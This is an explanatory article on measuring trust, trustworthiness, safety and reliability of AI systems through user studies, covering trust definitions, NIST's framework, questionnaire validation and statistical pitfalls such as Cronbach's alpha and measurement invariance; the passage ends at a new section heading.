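# Measuring the trustworthiness, safety and reliability of AI systems through user studies

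## What do trustworthiness, safety and reliability mean when people use an AI system?

In a user study of an AI system, people use the system and researchers record their answers, their behaviour or what happens to them afterwards. Developers run such studies before and after release, and academics run them to learn how people work with machines. Both groups often present the results as findings about how trustworthy, safe or reliable the system is. Trust is a subject of psychology and of research on organisations, while reliability and safety belong mostly to engineering. A user can rate all three on the same seven-point scale after twenty minutes with a chatbot, but it is far from obvious that these ratings bear on the properties an engineer has in mind.

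Suppose a woman with a fever and a stiff neck describes her symptoms to a medical chatbot late at night, and it tells her she can wait until morning to see a doctor. Calling the chatbot reliable is a claim about thousands of conversations like hers. Calling it safe is a claim about how many of those conversations end in harm, and about how much harm is too much. Calling it trustworthy means that she would have good grounds to act on its answer. She can't check any of these claims from her one conversation. She can say whether she trusts the chatbot, but she may trust it without good grounds.

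### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in machines starts from one of two definitions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you. This definition was written with colleagues and bosses in mind, and it applies whether or not you can monitor or control the other party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a definition that also covers machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose.

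The difference matters for measurement because an attitude is an opinion about the chatbot, whereas willingness also depends on the stakes. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two definitions, combines them in one model, in which a person weighs their attitude against the risk they perceive to form an intention. The woman may have the same opinion of the chatbot when she asks about a blister as when she asks about her baby's fever, but be willing to act only on the answer about the blister. If a researcher asks "how much do you trust this system?" without saying what is at stake, each participant has to imagine the stakes for themselves.

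Lee and See explain trust with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The resulting behaviour is reliance, which means acting on a system's output or handing it a task. Circumstances often prevent reliance. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Mayer and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which people cooperate with someone they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because they have no alternative. They also distinguish trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody brings that boss bad news. Similarly, a chatbot that tells every user to see a doctor is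 predictable, but users have no reason to consult it.

Trustworthiness means the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that would justify trust. Mayer and colleagues divided the grounds for trusting somebody into ability, benevolence and integrity, and Colquitt and Rodell, in *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness*, use the same division to distinguish these grounds from trust itself. For the chatbot, ability is roughly the share of cases it gets right. Benevolence and integrity are hard to ascribe to software, but it is easy enough to ask about them in the company behind it, for example whether the company earns a fee for every appointment the chatbot recommends or sells the symptom records. Mayer and colleagues' model deals with these grounds as the trusting person perceives them, and that perception may be wrong.

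Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the company behind a medical chatbot replaces its model with a cheaper, worse one and leaves the interface unchanged. The chatbot becomes less trustworthy, but users trust it and follow its advice as much as before. Now suppose the model stays the same and a newspaper reports that the chatbot missed a case of meningitis. A man who lives two hours from the nearest clinic loses his trust in the chatbot but keeps following its advice because he has no alternative. Then a walk-in clinic opens on his street and he takes his symptoms there instead. His reliance drops to zero, although neither his opinion of the chatbot nor its error rate has changed since the newspaper story. A survey would detect his loss of trust and a usage log would detect his drop in reliance, but neither would detect the switch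 to a worse model.

Researchers usually worry about a mismatch between these quantities. Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). In Lee and See's example of over-reliance, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of under-reliance, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See also distinguish resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. People who trust a chatbot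 that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time have poor resolution, even if their average level of trust looks sensible.

### Safety, and two things called reliability

A workable definition is that an AI system is safe when the risk of harm from it is acceptable in a given context of use. Safety can't mean the absence of harm for a medical chatbot. If it tells some people to stay at home, it will eventually say this to someone who needs hospital care, and if it sends everyone to hospital, it also does harm by filling the waiting room.

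Both halves of that definition matter. Suppose 10,000 people consult the chatbot, 1% of them have an emergency, and the chatbot misses 5% of emergencies. It would then wrongly tell five of the 100 people with emergencies to wait. On a student health site where one visitor in a thousand has an emergency, the same miss rate would lead to an expected 0.5 such errors per 10,000 visitors, a tenth of the risk. Whether five errors are acceptable depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot. If 20 of the 100 would have stayed at home, five is an improvement. Researchers can estimate all of these numbers, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and defend that decision.

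The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a stricter definition. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's guidance on managing AI risk, takes from an international standard the rule that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. No symptom checker would meet this rule if it were read literally. In practice, people probably still judge which risks are acceptable when they define the conditions, for instance by deciding that a symptom checker is for adults and not for chest pain.

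NIST takes its definition of reliability from the same standard, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given period and under given conditions. This is system reliability, which a tester could estimate for the chatbot by submitting the same 200 case descriptions every week for several months and counting how often the advice is right.

Measurement reliability is how consistently an instrument, such as a questionnaire, gives the same reading when the thing it measures has not changed. Unlike system reliability, it does not require correctness. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning has excellent measurement reliability. A chatbot that tells every user with crushing chest pain to lie down is just as consistent, but it is unreliable as a system because it should send them to hospital. So when a paper reports a reliability of 0.9 for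 its trust questionnaire, that figure does not measure the reliability of the AI.

A system can also be safe without being reliable. A chatbot that is offline one evening in three is unreliable, but it may be quite safe if it shows the emergency number whenever it is down.

### Who is in a position to vouch for a system?

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) links reliability, safety and trustworthiness to what different groups must do to achieve them. In this account, reliability comes from technical practices: audit trails that let engineers analyse failures and near misses, benchmark tests, and continuous review of data quality and bias. Safety comes from management. Leaders commit to it, staff can report problems, internal boards review failures and near misses, and the organisation publishes reports of what went wrong. Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight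 by regulators, standards bodies, certifiers, auditors and insurers. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) summarises the scheme as three levels of governance: the team, the organisation and the industry.

For the symptom chatbot, this means that engineers log every conversation, a company board examines each missed emergency, and a medical regulator or outside auditor can inspect the logs and the board's work. None of this evidence is a user's opinion. Shneiderman chose "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it.

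In the same paper, Shneiderman also holds that users of mature technologies such as elevators, cameras and medical devices know when these are trusted, reliable and safe. That seems right for elevators, because users quickly see whether the doors open at the correct floor. It applies poorly to the chatbot, because a person who is told to stay at home and gets better usually never learns whether the advice was good or they were lucky. A more general weakness of Shneiderman's account is that good practices do not guarantee good results. A company can hold near-miss reviews every month and still release a chatbot that overlooks sepsis, so somebody has to measure the results as well.

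NIST divides the ground differently. Its guidance gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for and goes on doing it
- safe
- secure against attack, and resilient when something unexpected happens
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs
- explainable and interpretable: they can find out how it reached an output and what the output means
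- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

Shneiderman treats reliability, safety and trustworthiness as parallel properties and makes a different party responsible for each. NIST instead treats reliability and safety as characteristics of trustworthiness. "Valid and reliable" is the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and warns that the characteristics trade off against one another. It also calls trustworthiness "a social concept" that is only as strong as its weakest characteristics. A chatbot that is very accurate but doesn't protect its users' medical records would therefore rate poorly on trustworthiness.

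The list comes from version 1.0 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST released that version on January 26, 2023 and is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. One reason, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) page, is that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is among the seven characteristics, although the text on fairness comes close to diversity, equity and inclusion.

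### How a construct becomes a number

Trust, trustworthiness and safety are constructs, abstract qualities that researchers can measure only through indicators. To measure a construct, researchers define it, choose indicators, collect readings, and set a rule for combining the readings into a score. For trust in the chatbot, they might write five statements, such as "I would follow this advice without checking it elsewhere", and ask people to rate their agreement from 1 to 7. A person who answers 6, 5, 7, 4 and 6 gets a mean of 5.6. Other researchers could choose differently at every step. Taking the mean, for instance, assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7, and that all five statements matter equally. Scoring tests of the system itself involves similar choices. If researchers count the share of cases in which the chatbot agrees with a panel of doctors, they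 give a missed heart attack the same weight as a needless visit about a cold.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct that its makers say it captures. Researchers usually look for four kinds of evidence:

- Content validity: the indicators cover the whole construct, so that a trust questionnaire asks about willingness to take a risk as well as about accuracy.
- Criterion validity: the score matches or predicts something that matters outside the questionnaire, such as whether people who score high really follow the advice.
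- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: the score stays distinct from measures of other constructs, such as how much people enjoyed the conversation.

NIST's word "valid" means something else, namely objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use.

A measure can be reliable without being valid, as the bathroom scale shows. The opposite failure costs something too, because noise in an instrument hides real relationships. In classical test theory, the correlation that researchers observe between two measures is

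$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \, \rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the measurement reliabilities of the two instruments. If trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.5, and the two instruments have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the study will show a correlation of about 0.37.

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two conferences on the ethics of AI, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). They screened 235 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that engaged with it as a measure, a result or a main theme. On measurement, they mainly criticise the field for conflating trust, a psychological state, with trustworthiness, the properties that warrant it. Under the heading of trustworthiness, some papers used rating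 scales, some counted how often a participant's answer agreed with the AI's, and others reported technical scores such as precision and recall. Mehrotra and colleagues recommend separating actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is what a person concludes about the system. The symptom chatbot's mean rating of 5.6 measures perceived trustworthiness at best, and it would not change on the night when the company swapped in the cheaper model.

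Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly report any verification or validation. Mehrotra and colleagues use those words as quality standards do, to mean objective evidence that a system has the properties in question, so the figure is not a direct count of untested questionnaires, but it suggests that checking is rare. Safety and system reliability were each a dimension of trustworthiness in only three papers, compared with 21 for transparency. The sample is narrow, since much of the experimental work on trust appears in journals on human factors and human-computer interaction. When three of the reviewers independently classified a quarter of the papers, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They needed about two months of discussion and recoding to reach 0.91.

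### Is trust itself worth measuring?

One response to this confusion is to stop putting numbers on trust. In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, Smith argues that a person's trust in a system is "complex, transient, and personal" and hard to measure, while the system's trustworthiness can be measured. Smith gives the example of a colleague, Robin, who has had good results from a generative AI system in creative work and then uses it to retrieve specific wording, which it does less well. Robin comes to distrust the system and may avoid it even where it would help, so a trust score from Robin would depend heavily on when the survey took place.

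Stanton and Jensen (2021) take the opposing position in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft they wrote for NIST. They argue that a system's actual trustworthiness affects trust only as far as the user perceives it, so researchers have to measure that perception. They take an example from Bonnie Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation. Some people use automated banking machines and others do not, but the machines are the same for everyone, so the difference must lie in the people. NIST withdrew the draft on January 4, 2023, about three weeks before it released the framework, so the draft has no official standing.

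Stanton and Jensen sketch what such a measurement could look like. For a user $u$, a system $s$ and a context $a$, trust is the user's general readiness to trust AI (user trust potential, UTP) multiplied by the perceived trustworthiness of the system. The latter is the product of user experience (UX) and perceived technical trustworthiness (PTT):

$$T(u,s,a) = \text{UTP} \times \text{UX} \times \text{PTT}, \qquad \text{PTT} = \sum_{c=1}^{9} p_c \, \frac{m_c}{r_a}$$

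The sum runs over nine characteristics, including accuracy, reliability, safety, accountability and privacy. The weight $p_c$ is the user's importance rating for a characteristic divided by the sum of all nine ratings. $m_c$ is the measured value of the characteristic, and $r_a$ is the risk of the context on a scale from 1 to 10.

In their medical example, a doctor in critical care rates the importance of accuracy at 9, out of ratings that total 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138 (the draft misprints it as 0.1238). Accuracy of 90% divided by a risk of 10 gives 0.09, and multiplying this by the weight adds about 0.012 to the total. For a student using a music recommender, the same 90% accuracy has a weight of 9/44 and a risk of only 2, so it adds 0.092, more than seven times as much. Across all nine characteristics, the PTT is about 0.07 for the medical system and 0.29 for the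 music recommender, even though the recommender has a safety value of 5% and a privacy value of zero.

It is plausible that higher risk lowers trust, since people ask less of a playlist than of a diagnosis, but the formula makes the effect implausibly large. At a risk of 10, even a system with perfect marks on every characteristic reaches a PTT of only 0.1, which would cap the probability that a doctor trusts it at 10%. Because the formula adds up the characteristics, strengths can also make up for failures. The doctor gives accountability the highest importance rating and the medical system scores 0% on it, yet the system still gets credit for its other characteristics. Under the weakest-characteristic rule that NIST adopted in 2023, the same zero would make the whole system untrustworthy. Stanton and Jensen call their formulas illustrative, and they list how to rate risk among their open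 questions.

Smith agrees with Stanton and Jensen that perceptions of trustworthiness matter, but wants to study them with qualitative methods such as talking to users. They disagree about whether it is worth measuring trust as a number. The older experimental record favours Stanton and Jensen here. In the studies they review, operators of automated systems could report how much they trusted the automation, and their reported trust varied sensibly with the properties of the system and correlated with use. Trust is transient, but body temperature also changes by the hour and people still measure it. The changes are a reason to measure trust more than once and record when. Smith's stronger point is that trust is personal, since an average over people with different stakes can hide most of what matters about one of them, such as the woman with the stiff neck.

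Smith's other claim, that trustworthiness can be measured, is questionable. Parts of it can be, such as the chatbot's miss rate. But Mehrotra and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for how much trustworthiness a given performance or explainability score represents, and no single correct way to put such scores on a common scale. Someone has to choose the weights, as the doctor did. Mehrotra and colleagues also doubt that vendors will volunteer the evidence, since information that lowers trust to its proper level reduces sales. Researchers still need to measure the system as well as its users, because a mean trust of 5.6 out of 7 is good if the chatbot misses one emergency in a hundred but alarming if it misses thirty.

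## What do trust questionnaires measure?

People fill in a trust questionnaire, which researchers call a scale, after using an AI system, watching it work or reading about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure that trust by questionnaire.

Trust questionnaires are easy to write, and many researchers write their own. Kohn et al. (2021) complain that novices in particular tend to use unvalidated, home-made measures. The alternative is a scale whose developers have collected evidence about what it measures.

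### How researchers build a scale

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures trust and distrust in health advice from AI. Kopka and colleagues defined trust as willingness to follow the advice because you expect it to help you, and distrust as avoiding the advice because you expect it to harm you. From these definitions, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote candidate statements (items), some about expected health outcomes and others about feelings such as reassurance or worry. Software removed near-duplicates and items that did not group consistently with others, which left 28. Ten experts rated how relevant each item was, Kopka and colleagues kept ten items, and thirty lay people checked that the wording was clear.

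A trial with 385 people in the UK followed. Each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. They then read an AI's advice, chose again, and filled in the scale.

Ratings from a trial like this go into a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together across people. The simplest model has one factor:

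$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i F + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's rating of item $i$, and $F$ is the person's level on an unobserved factor, such as trust. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item depends on the factor, the intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected rating when $F$ is zero, and $e_i$ is everything else that affects the rating. If the items have only one factor in common, and the ratings and the factor are standardised, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If they correlate much more strongly, they share something that the other items lack, and the model probably needs a second factor.

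In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers do not set the number of factors in advance. They often choose it by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data of the same size. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify in advance which item belongs to which factor and check how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations between items. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually consider values above 0.95 good. Confirming a structure found through exploration requires new participants, because the structure partly reflects chance patterns in the original sample. Kopka and colleagues took their two factors, trust and distrust, from theory, and the model fitted well (CFI = 0.98).

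### What a high alpha leaves open

Developers also check internal consistency, a form of measurement reliability, usually with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and the mean correlation between them, $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

With 12 items and a mean correlation of 0.4, alpha is 4.8 / 5.4 = 0.89, which most researchers would be happy to report. A correlation of 0.4 is modest, since two such items share only 16% of their variance. Much of the high value comes from the number of items. Three items with the same mean correlation would give an alpha of only 0.67.

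The formula uses only the mean of the correlations, so their pattern doesn't affect alpha. For example, a scale might have seven items about one thing and five about another. If items within a group correlate at 0.7 and items from different groups at 0.13, the mean over all 66 pairs is still about 0.4 and alpha is still 0.89. But the total scores for the two groups correlate at only about 0.17, so the scale measures two nearly unrelated things.

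Alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. Twelve statements about how pleasant a chatbot was could easily reach an alpha of 0.89 too. If people give high trust ratings mainly because they enjoyed the conversation, alpha will be high for that reason. To rule this out, researchers need evidence of discriminant validity.

### The twelve statements of Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The standard scale in this field is older than modern AI. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in a journal in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", express distrust. The other seven count towards trust, including "I am confident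 in the system", "The system has integrity" and, oddly, "I am familiar with the system".

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their trust questionnaire on data, whereas earlier ones were based on theories of trust. First, seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged which of 138 words were related to trust and added words of their own. Then 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or to distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 of these words. Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to group the words by similarity, then wrote one statement for each group. For example, they wrote "The system is reliable" for the group of honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship and love.

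Nobody in these experiments rated an actual system. The third experiment had separate conditions for trust in general, trust between people and trust in machines, with ten people in each, so the groups of words rest on very few people's judgments. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales say that Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the groups behind the scale seem to match the results for trust between people. They appear to be right, because "mistrust" is with "suspicion" both in those groups and in the results for people, but next to "betray" in the results for machines. The scale for trust in machines may therefore be based on how ten people sorted words about other people.

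Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and wanted someone to validate it, for instance by letting a system get worse and checking that ratings and use both fell. Other researchers adopted it anyway, and Scharowski and colleagues call it by far the most frequently used trust questionnaire in research on people and AI. Researchers probably chose it largely for convenience. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) attributes the wide use of self-report trust measures to their availability and ease. The scale's statements also mention only "the system", so they fit an autopilot as well as a chatbot.

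### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because words' ratings for trust in machines correlated at −0.95 with their ratings for distrust. This correlation across words shows that people who know English associate "honesty" with trust and "deception" with distrust. To find out whether one person can both trust and distrust the same system, researchers would need to correlate trust and distrust across people. For example, a patient might be confident in a chatbot's medical knowledge and still suspect that it steers her towards paid appointments.

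Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale in a preregistered online experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with a chatbot or an automated vehicle. An earlier version of the paper, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), explains that the AI performed well in one condition and made mistakes in the other. A model with a single trust factor fitted the ratings poorly, and the scale reached acceptable quality only with separate factors for trust and distrust. Other researchers had found the same split with older kinds of automation in 2008, and three members of the team had found it in a preliminary study of an AI that valued real estate.

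McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors. They had 270 people in the US read a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. "I am wary of the system" loaded on both factors, at 0.40 and 0.48. Alpha for all twelve items was 0.94, and they cite this high consistency as a reason to keep using the scale as a measure of a single concept. This is a weak reason, because a scale with two factors can also have an alpha this high.

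They also raise the better objection that the second factor may be an artefact of wording. All five distrust items on the Jian scale are negative statements, and all seven trust items are positive ones. People who skim the form or tend to agree with every statement will answer the two sets inconsistently, and this alone can produce two factors. A good test would include trust items in negative words ("I would not bother to check this system's answers") and distrust items in positive words ("I would feel safer with a second opinion"), to see whether the items group by meaning or by wording.

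There is strong evidence that the twelve ratings reflect more than one factor, but weaker evidence that the second factor is distrust. Either way, it makes sense to report separate scores for the trust and distrust items. Suppose one person answers 4 to every item and another answers 6 to every item. If a researcher reverses the five distrust items and averages them with the seven trust items, as many do, the first person scores 4.0 and the second 4.3. From these averages, the researcher could not tell that the first person has no strong opinion, while the second either has mixed feelings or did not read the questions.

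*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found evidence that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. One possible cause is item order, because the original form always puts the five distrust statements before the seven trust statements. Researchers can shuffle the items for each participant so that a fixed order does not bias everyone's answers in the same direction, but the resulting averages may not be comparable with those from studies that used the original order.

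### Three questions instead of twelve

Twelve items are too many for someone in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short version, the S-TIAS. Its three items cover whether the person is confident in the AI, finds it reliable, and can trust it. McGrath and colleagues chose the items that agreed best with the total score and with people's stated intention to use the system. They then tested the short version on two new samples of about 180 people, half of whom filled in the long version for comparison.

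In the first test, people read that a phone-plan assistant had previously served them well or badly. The good assistant averaged 5.2 on the short scale and the bad one 2.7, a difference of 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.6 on the long scale. In the second test, the bad assistant had put sponsored plans at the top of its list without telling the user. It again scored lower on the short scale (2.9 against 5.3), although none of the scale's items is about integrity. A low score on the short scale therefore doesn't show whether people doubt an assistant's competence or its motives.

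Alpha for the three S-TIAS items was 0.97, which requires a mean correlation of about 0.92, so people answered them almost as if they were the same question. Kopka and colleagues repeat other researchers' objection that most trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust itself. The two are distinct, since "The system is reliable" describes the system and "I can trust the system" describes the person's attitude to it. But the S-TIAS has one item about the system and two about the person's attitude, and the answers to all three rose and fell together. The two are therefore hard to tell apart, at least in answers that people give just after reading about a system's record.

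### A pilot in which published scales failed

The studies described so far set out to evaluate a scale. In *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues instead needed scales for an ordinary user study of AI chatbots, in which they wanted to measure trust, AI literacy, fairness and risk. They first searched for existing instruments and found eleven validated scales for AI literacy but little for fairness. Of 43 earlier studies of perceived fairness, 19 had used a single question, and only one had validated its measure even in part.

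They then piloted four scales with 122 people in the US, recruited on the survey platform Prolific and balanced between men and women. They measured literacy with the most cited validated scale, which has 12 items, and trust with the 12-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, validated by its developers for "intelligent systems". They adapted the fairness scale from research on organisations and wrote the risk scale themselves from a published taxonomy of AI risks. For each scale, they ran an exploratory factor analysis and flagged pairs of items that correlated below 0.3, because such items don't seem to measure the same thing.

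Tolsdorf and colleagues discarded the literacy scale because 47 of its 66 pairs of items had low correlations, its reliability was poor and the published factors did not appear. The trust scale did better, with only three low correlations and adequate alpha values, but it yielded three factors where its developers had reported four. The fairness scale yielded only one factor, so its separate scores for different kinds of fairness were not meaningful. The risk scale, which the researchers had written themselves, worked reasonably well, with meaningful solutions of one and three factors.

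A sample of 122 people gives fairly strong evidence about the literacy scale. If two items truly correlate at 0.5, a sample of this size will show a correlation below 0.3 less than 1% of the time, so chance can't explain 47 such pairs. The evidence about the trust scale is weaker, because two related factors can merge by chance in a small sample, and Tolsdorf and colleagues did not test the three-factor version on new people. Still, researchers who looked only at alpha would have seen nothing wrong with the trust scale, and would have reported four sub-scores that these participants' answers did not support.

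Tolsdorf and colleagues want researchers to set up a shared repository of scales that also documents failed validations. This would help because researchers often choose a scale by its number of citations and currently have no easy way to find out that it failed validation elsewhere.

### Scales for generative AI

Chatbots have led researchers to ask whether a trust scale should also cover how people feel about the system as a partner. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish instrumental trust, which concerns performance, from relational trust, which grows out of something like a social relationship. They collected 63 items from existing scales, some of them about trust between people, and added nine of their own after interviews and focus groups. An exploratory analysis of answers from 1,546 people in China and the US yielded four factors: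 competence, benevolence and integrity, affective trust, and perceived risk. A survey of another 1,426 people confirmed these factors. The final scale has 22 items. Four of its five risk items are distrust statements from the Jian scale with "AI" in place of "system".

The six affective items include "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me". Answers to them agree well with one another (alpha = 0.94), but it is doubtful that they measure trust as Lee and See define it. A lonely person may be attached to a chatbot but not believe what it says about drug doses, and an accountant who trusts it with a tax return may find the idea of friendship with it silly. Scores on the whole scale correlated at 0.38 with how addicted to AI people said they were. Sun and colleagues count this as evidence that the scale predicts engagement, but it could equally mean that part of the scale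 measures attachment.

A scale from China similarly separates practical, or instrumental, trust from relational trust, and adds a third component called transparency-grounded trust. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) started with 14 items, tested them on 127 people and refined them using 68 interviews at a high school. They then surveyed 934 people, using 455 responses for the exploratory analysis and 479 for the confirmatory one. The final scale has ten items across the three components. The three-factor model fitted far better than a single-factor model, with a CFI of 0.97 against 0.77.

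Lai and colleagues reached this good fit after dropping their two items about integrity, meaning truthfulness and non-deception. These items did not form a factor of their own and grouped mainly with the items on competence. As a result, their measure of trust has no item about whether the AI is honest, although it does have one about whether the AI cares about the user's health.

A more serious problem is that the transparency items are conditional, for example "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". A sceptic can agree strongly with this. Someone who answers 2 to every instrumental and relational item and 5 to every transparency item gets an overall score of 3.0, the same as someone who answers 3 throughout, but the first person doesn't trust the AI yet and is asking for reasons to. Consistent with this, when Lai and colleagues entered all three sub-scores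 in one statistical model, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may change how people answer. Reporting the three sub-scores separately would be safer than using the overall score.

Researchers do not agree on what a trust questionnaire should include. Lai and colleagues list eight other measures from 2025 and 2026. One has eight components, including attachment and faith, and another has benevolence, competence and reciprocity. A third counts suspending critical judgement as part of trust, although a developer who wanted calibrated trust would want users to do little of it. Two studies can therefore both report that "trust in generative AI" went up while measuring almost entirely different things.

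### When scores from two groups are comparable

Even with identical items, two groups' scores are comparable only if the same level of trust leads to the same ratings in both. To test this property, called measurement invariance, researchers use the factor model above. They first check that the items form the same factors in both groups, then that the loadings $\lambda_i$ are equal, and then that the intercepts $\tau_i$ are equal. Equal loadings are enough to compare how trust relates to something else, such as frequency of use, in the two groups. Comparing average scores also requires equal intercepts.

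For example, suppose people in two countries trust a chatbot equally, but people in one of them tend to give more generous ratings. If this raises every intercept by 0.5, their average score will be half a point higher. A company that compared the averages would wrongly conclude that people in that country trust the chatbot more.

Sun and colleagues' scale had equal loadings in China and the US, but some of its intercepts differed. A statistical model can allow for the items with unequal intercepts, but a simple comparison of the two countries' averages would mix differences in trust with differences in answering habits. The scale passed all the invariance tests between men and women. Lai and colleagues leave invariance testing to future research, so nobody knows yet whether scores on the Chinese scale would be comparable with scores on a translated version.

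People may also interpret the same item differently for different products. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, the good self-driving car averaged 4.6 and the good phone-plan assistant 5.0. This difference is weak evidence that people trust phone-plan assistants more, because "The system provides security" probably makes them think of crashes in the first case and of their personal data in the second. Many researchers also change the wording to suit their product. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the original items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few of them check the scale again afterwards.

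Fixed thresholds would let a developer look up whether a trust score is too high or too low. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes some for a revised version of the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine items, each rated from 1 to 5. It classes a mean score of up to 2.30 as undertrust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or more as overtrust. The thresholds are based on responses from 711 people who watched a video about facial recognition in policing and 227 who watched one about biometric payments. All filled in the scale and described their trust in words, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". Beltrão and colleagues used the scores of people at these two extremes to set the limits.

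This procedure doesn't take into account how well either system works, so a score of 3.7 need not be overtrust in Lee and See's sense. Beltrão and colleagues present the ranges as a starting point for interpretation, not a norm. They also warn that comparing scores from different assessments is problematic, because the video or demonstration people see affects their answers. They consider it possible to compare groups of respondents within one study.

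### What a comparison of two versions licenses

Within a single study, many of these faults matter much less. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to version A or version B of its symptom chatbot and gives everyone the same task and the same questionnaire. If the questionnaire inflates every score by some amount $b$, the inflation cancels:

$$(T_A + b) - (T_B + b) = T_A - T_B$$

Random assignment also balances out generous raters, since on average both groups will contain equally many. The validation studies support this use better than any other. In McGrath and colleagues' study, the good version of a medical app averaged 4.7 and the bad version 2.7, and the scale distinguished good from bad versions of every product they tested. But the differences were large and participants only read about them in a story, so these results don't show that the scale would detect a drop in accuracy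 from 95% to 92%.

With 100 people per version and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2/100) = 0.17. If version A averages 5.1 and version B 4.7, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.07 to 0.73. The company can conclude that people like these, after doing this task, report more trust in version A than in version B. It can't conclude that version A deserves more trust, that 5.1 is the right level, or that a competitor's chatbot that scored 4.9 in another study is less trusted. Finding out whether people would act on version A's advice more often requires a measure of behaviour.

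The bias also doesn't cancel if it differs between the versions. When both versions are good and most people answer 6 or 7, the scale has little room to show that one is better. A new version with a warmer tone could score higher on items about care and friendship even if people believe its medical advice no more than before. If the scale includes such relational items, the company should therefore compare the sub-scores as well as the total, and decide before the study which scores it cares about.

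## Can behaviour show whether people rely on an AI when they should?

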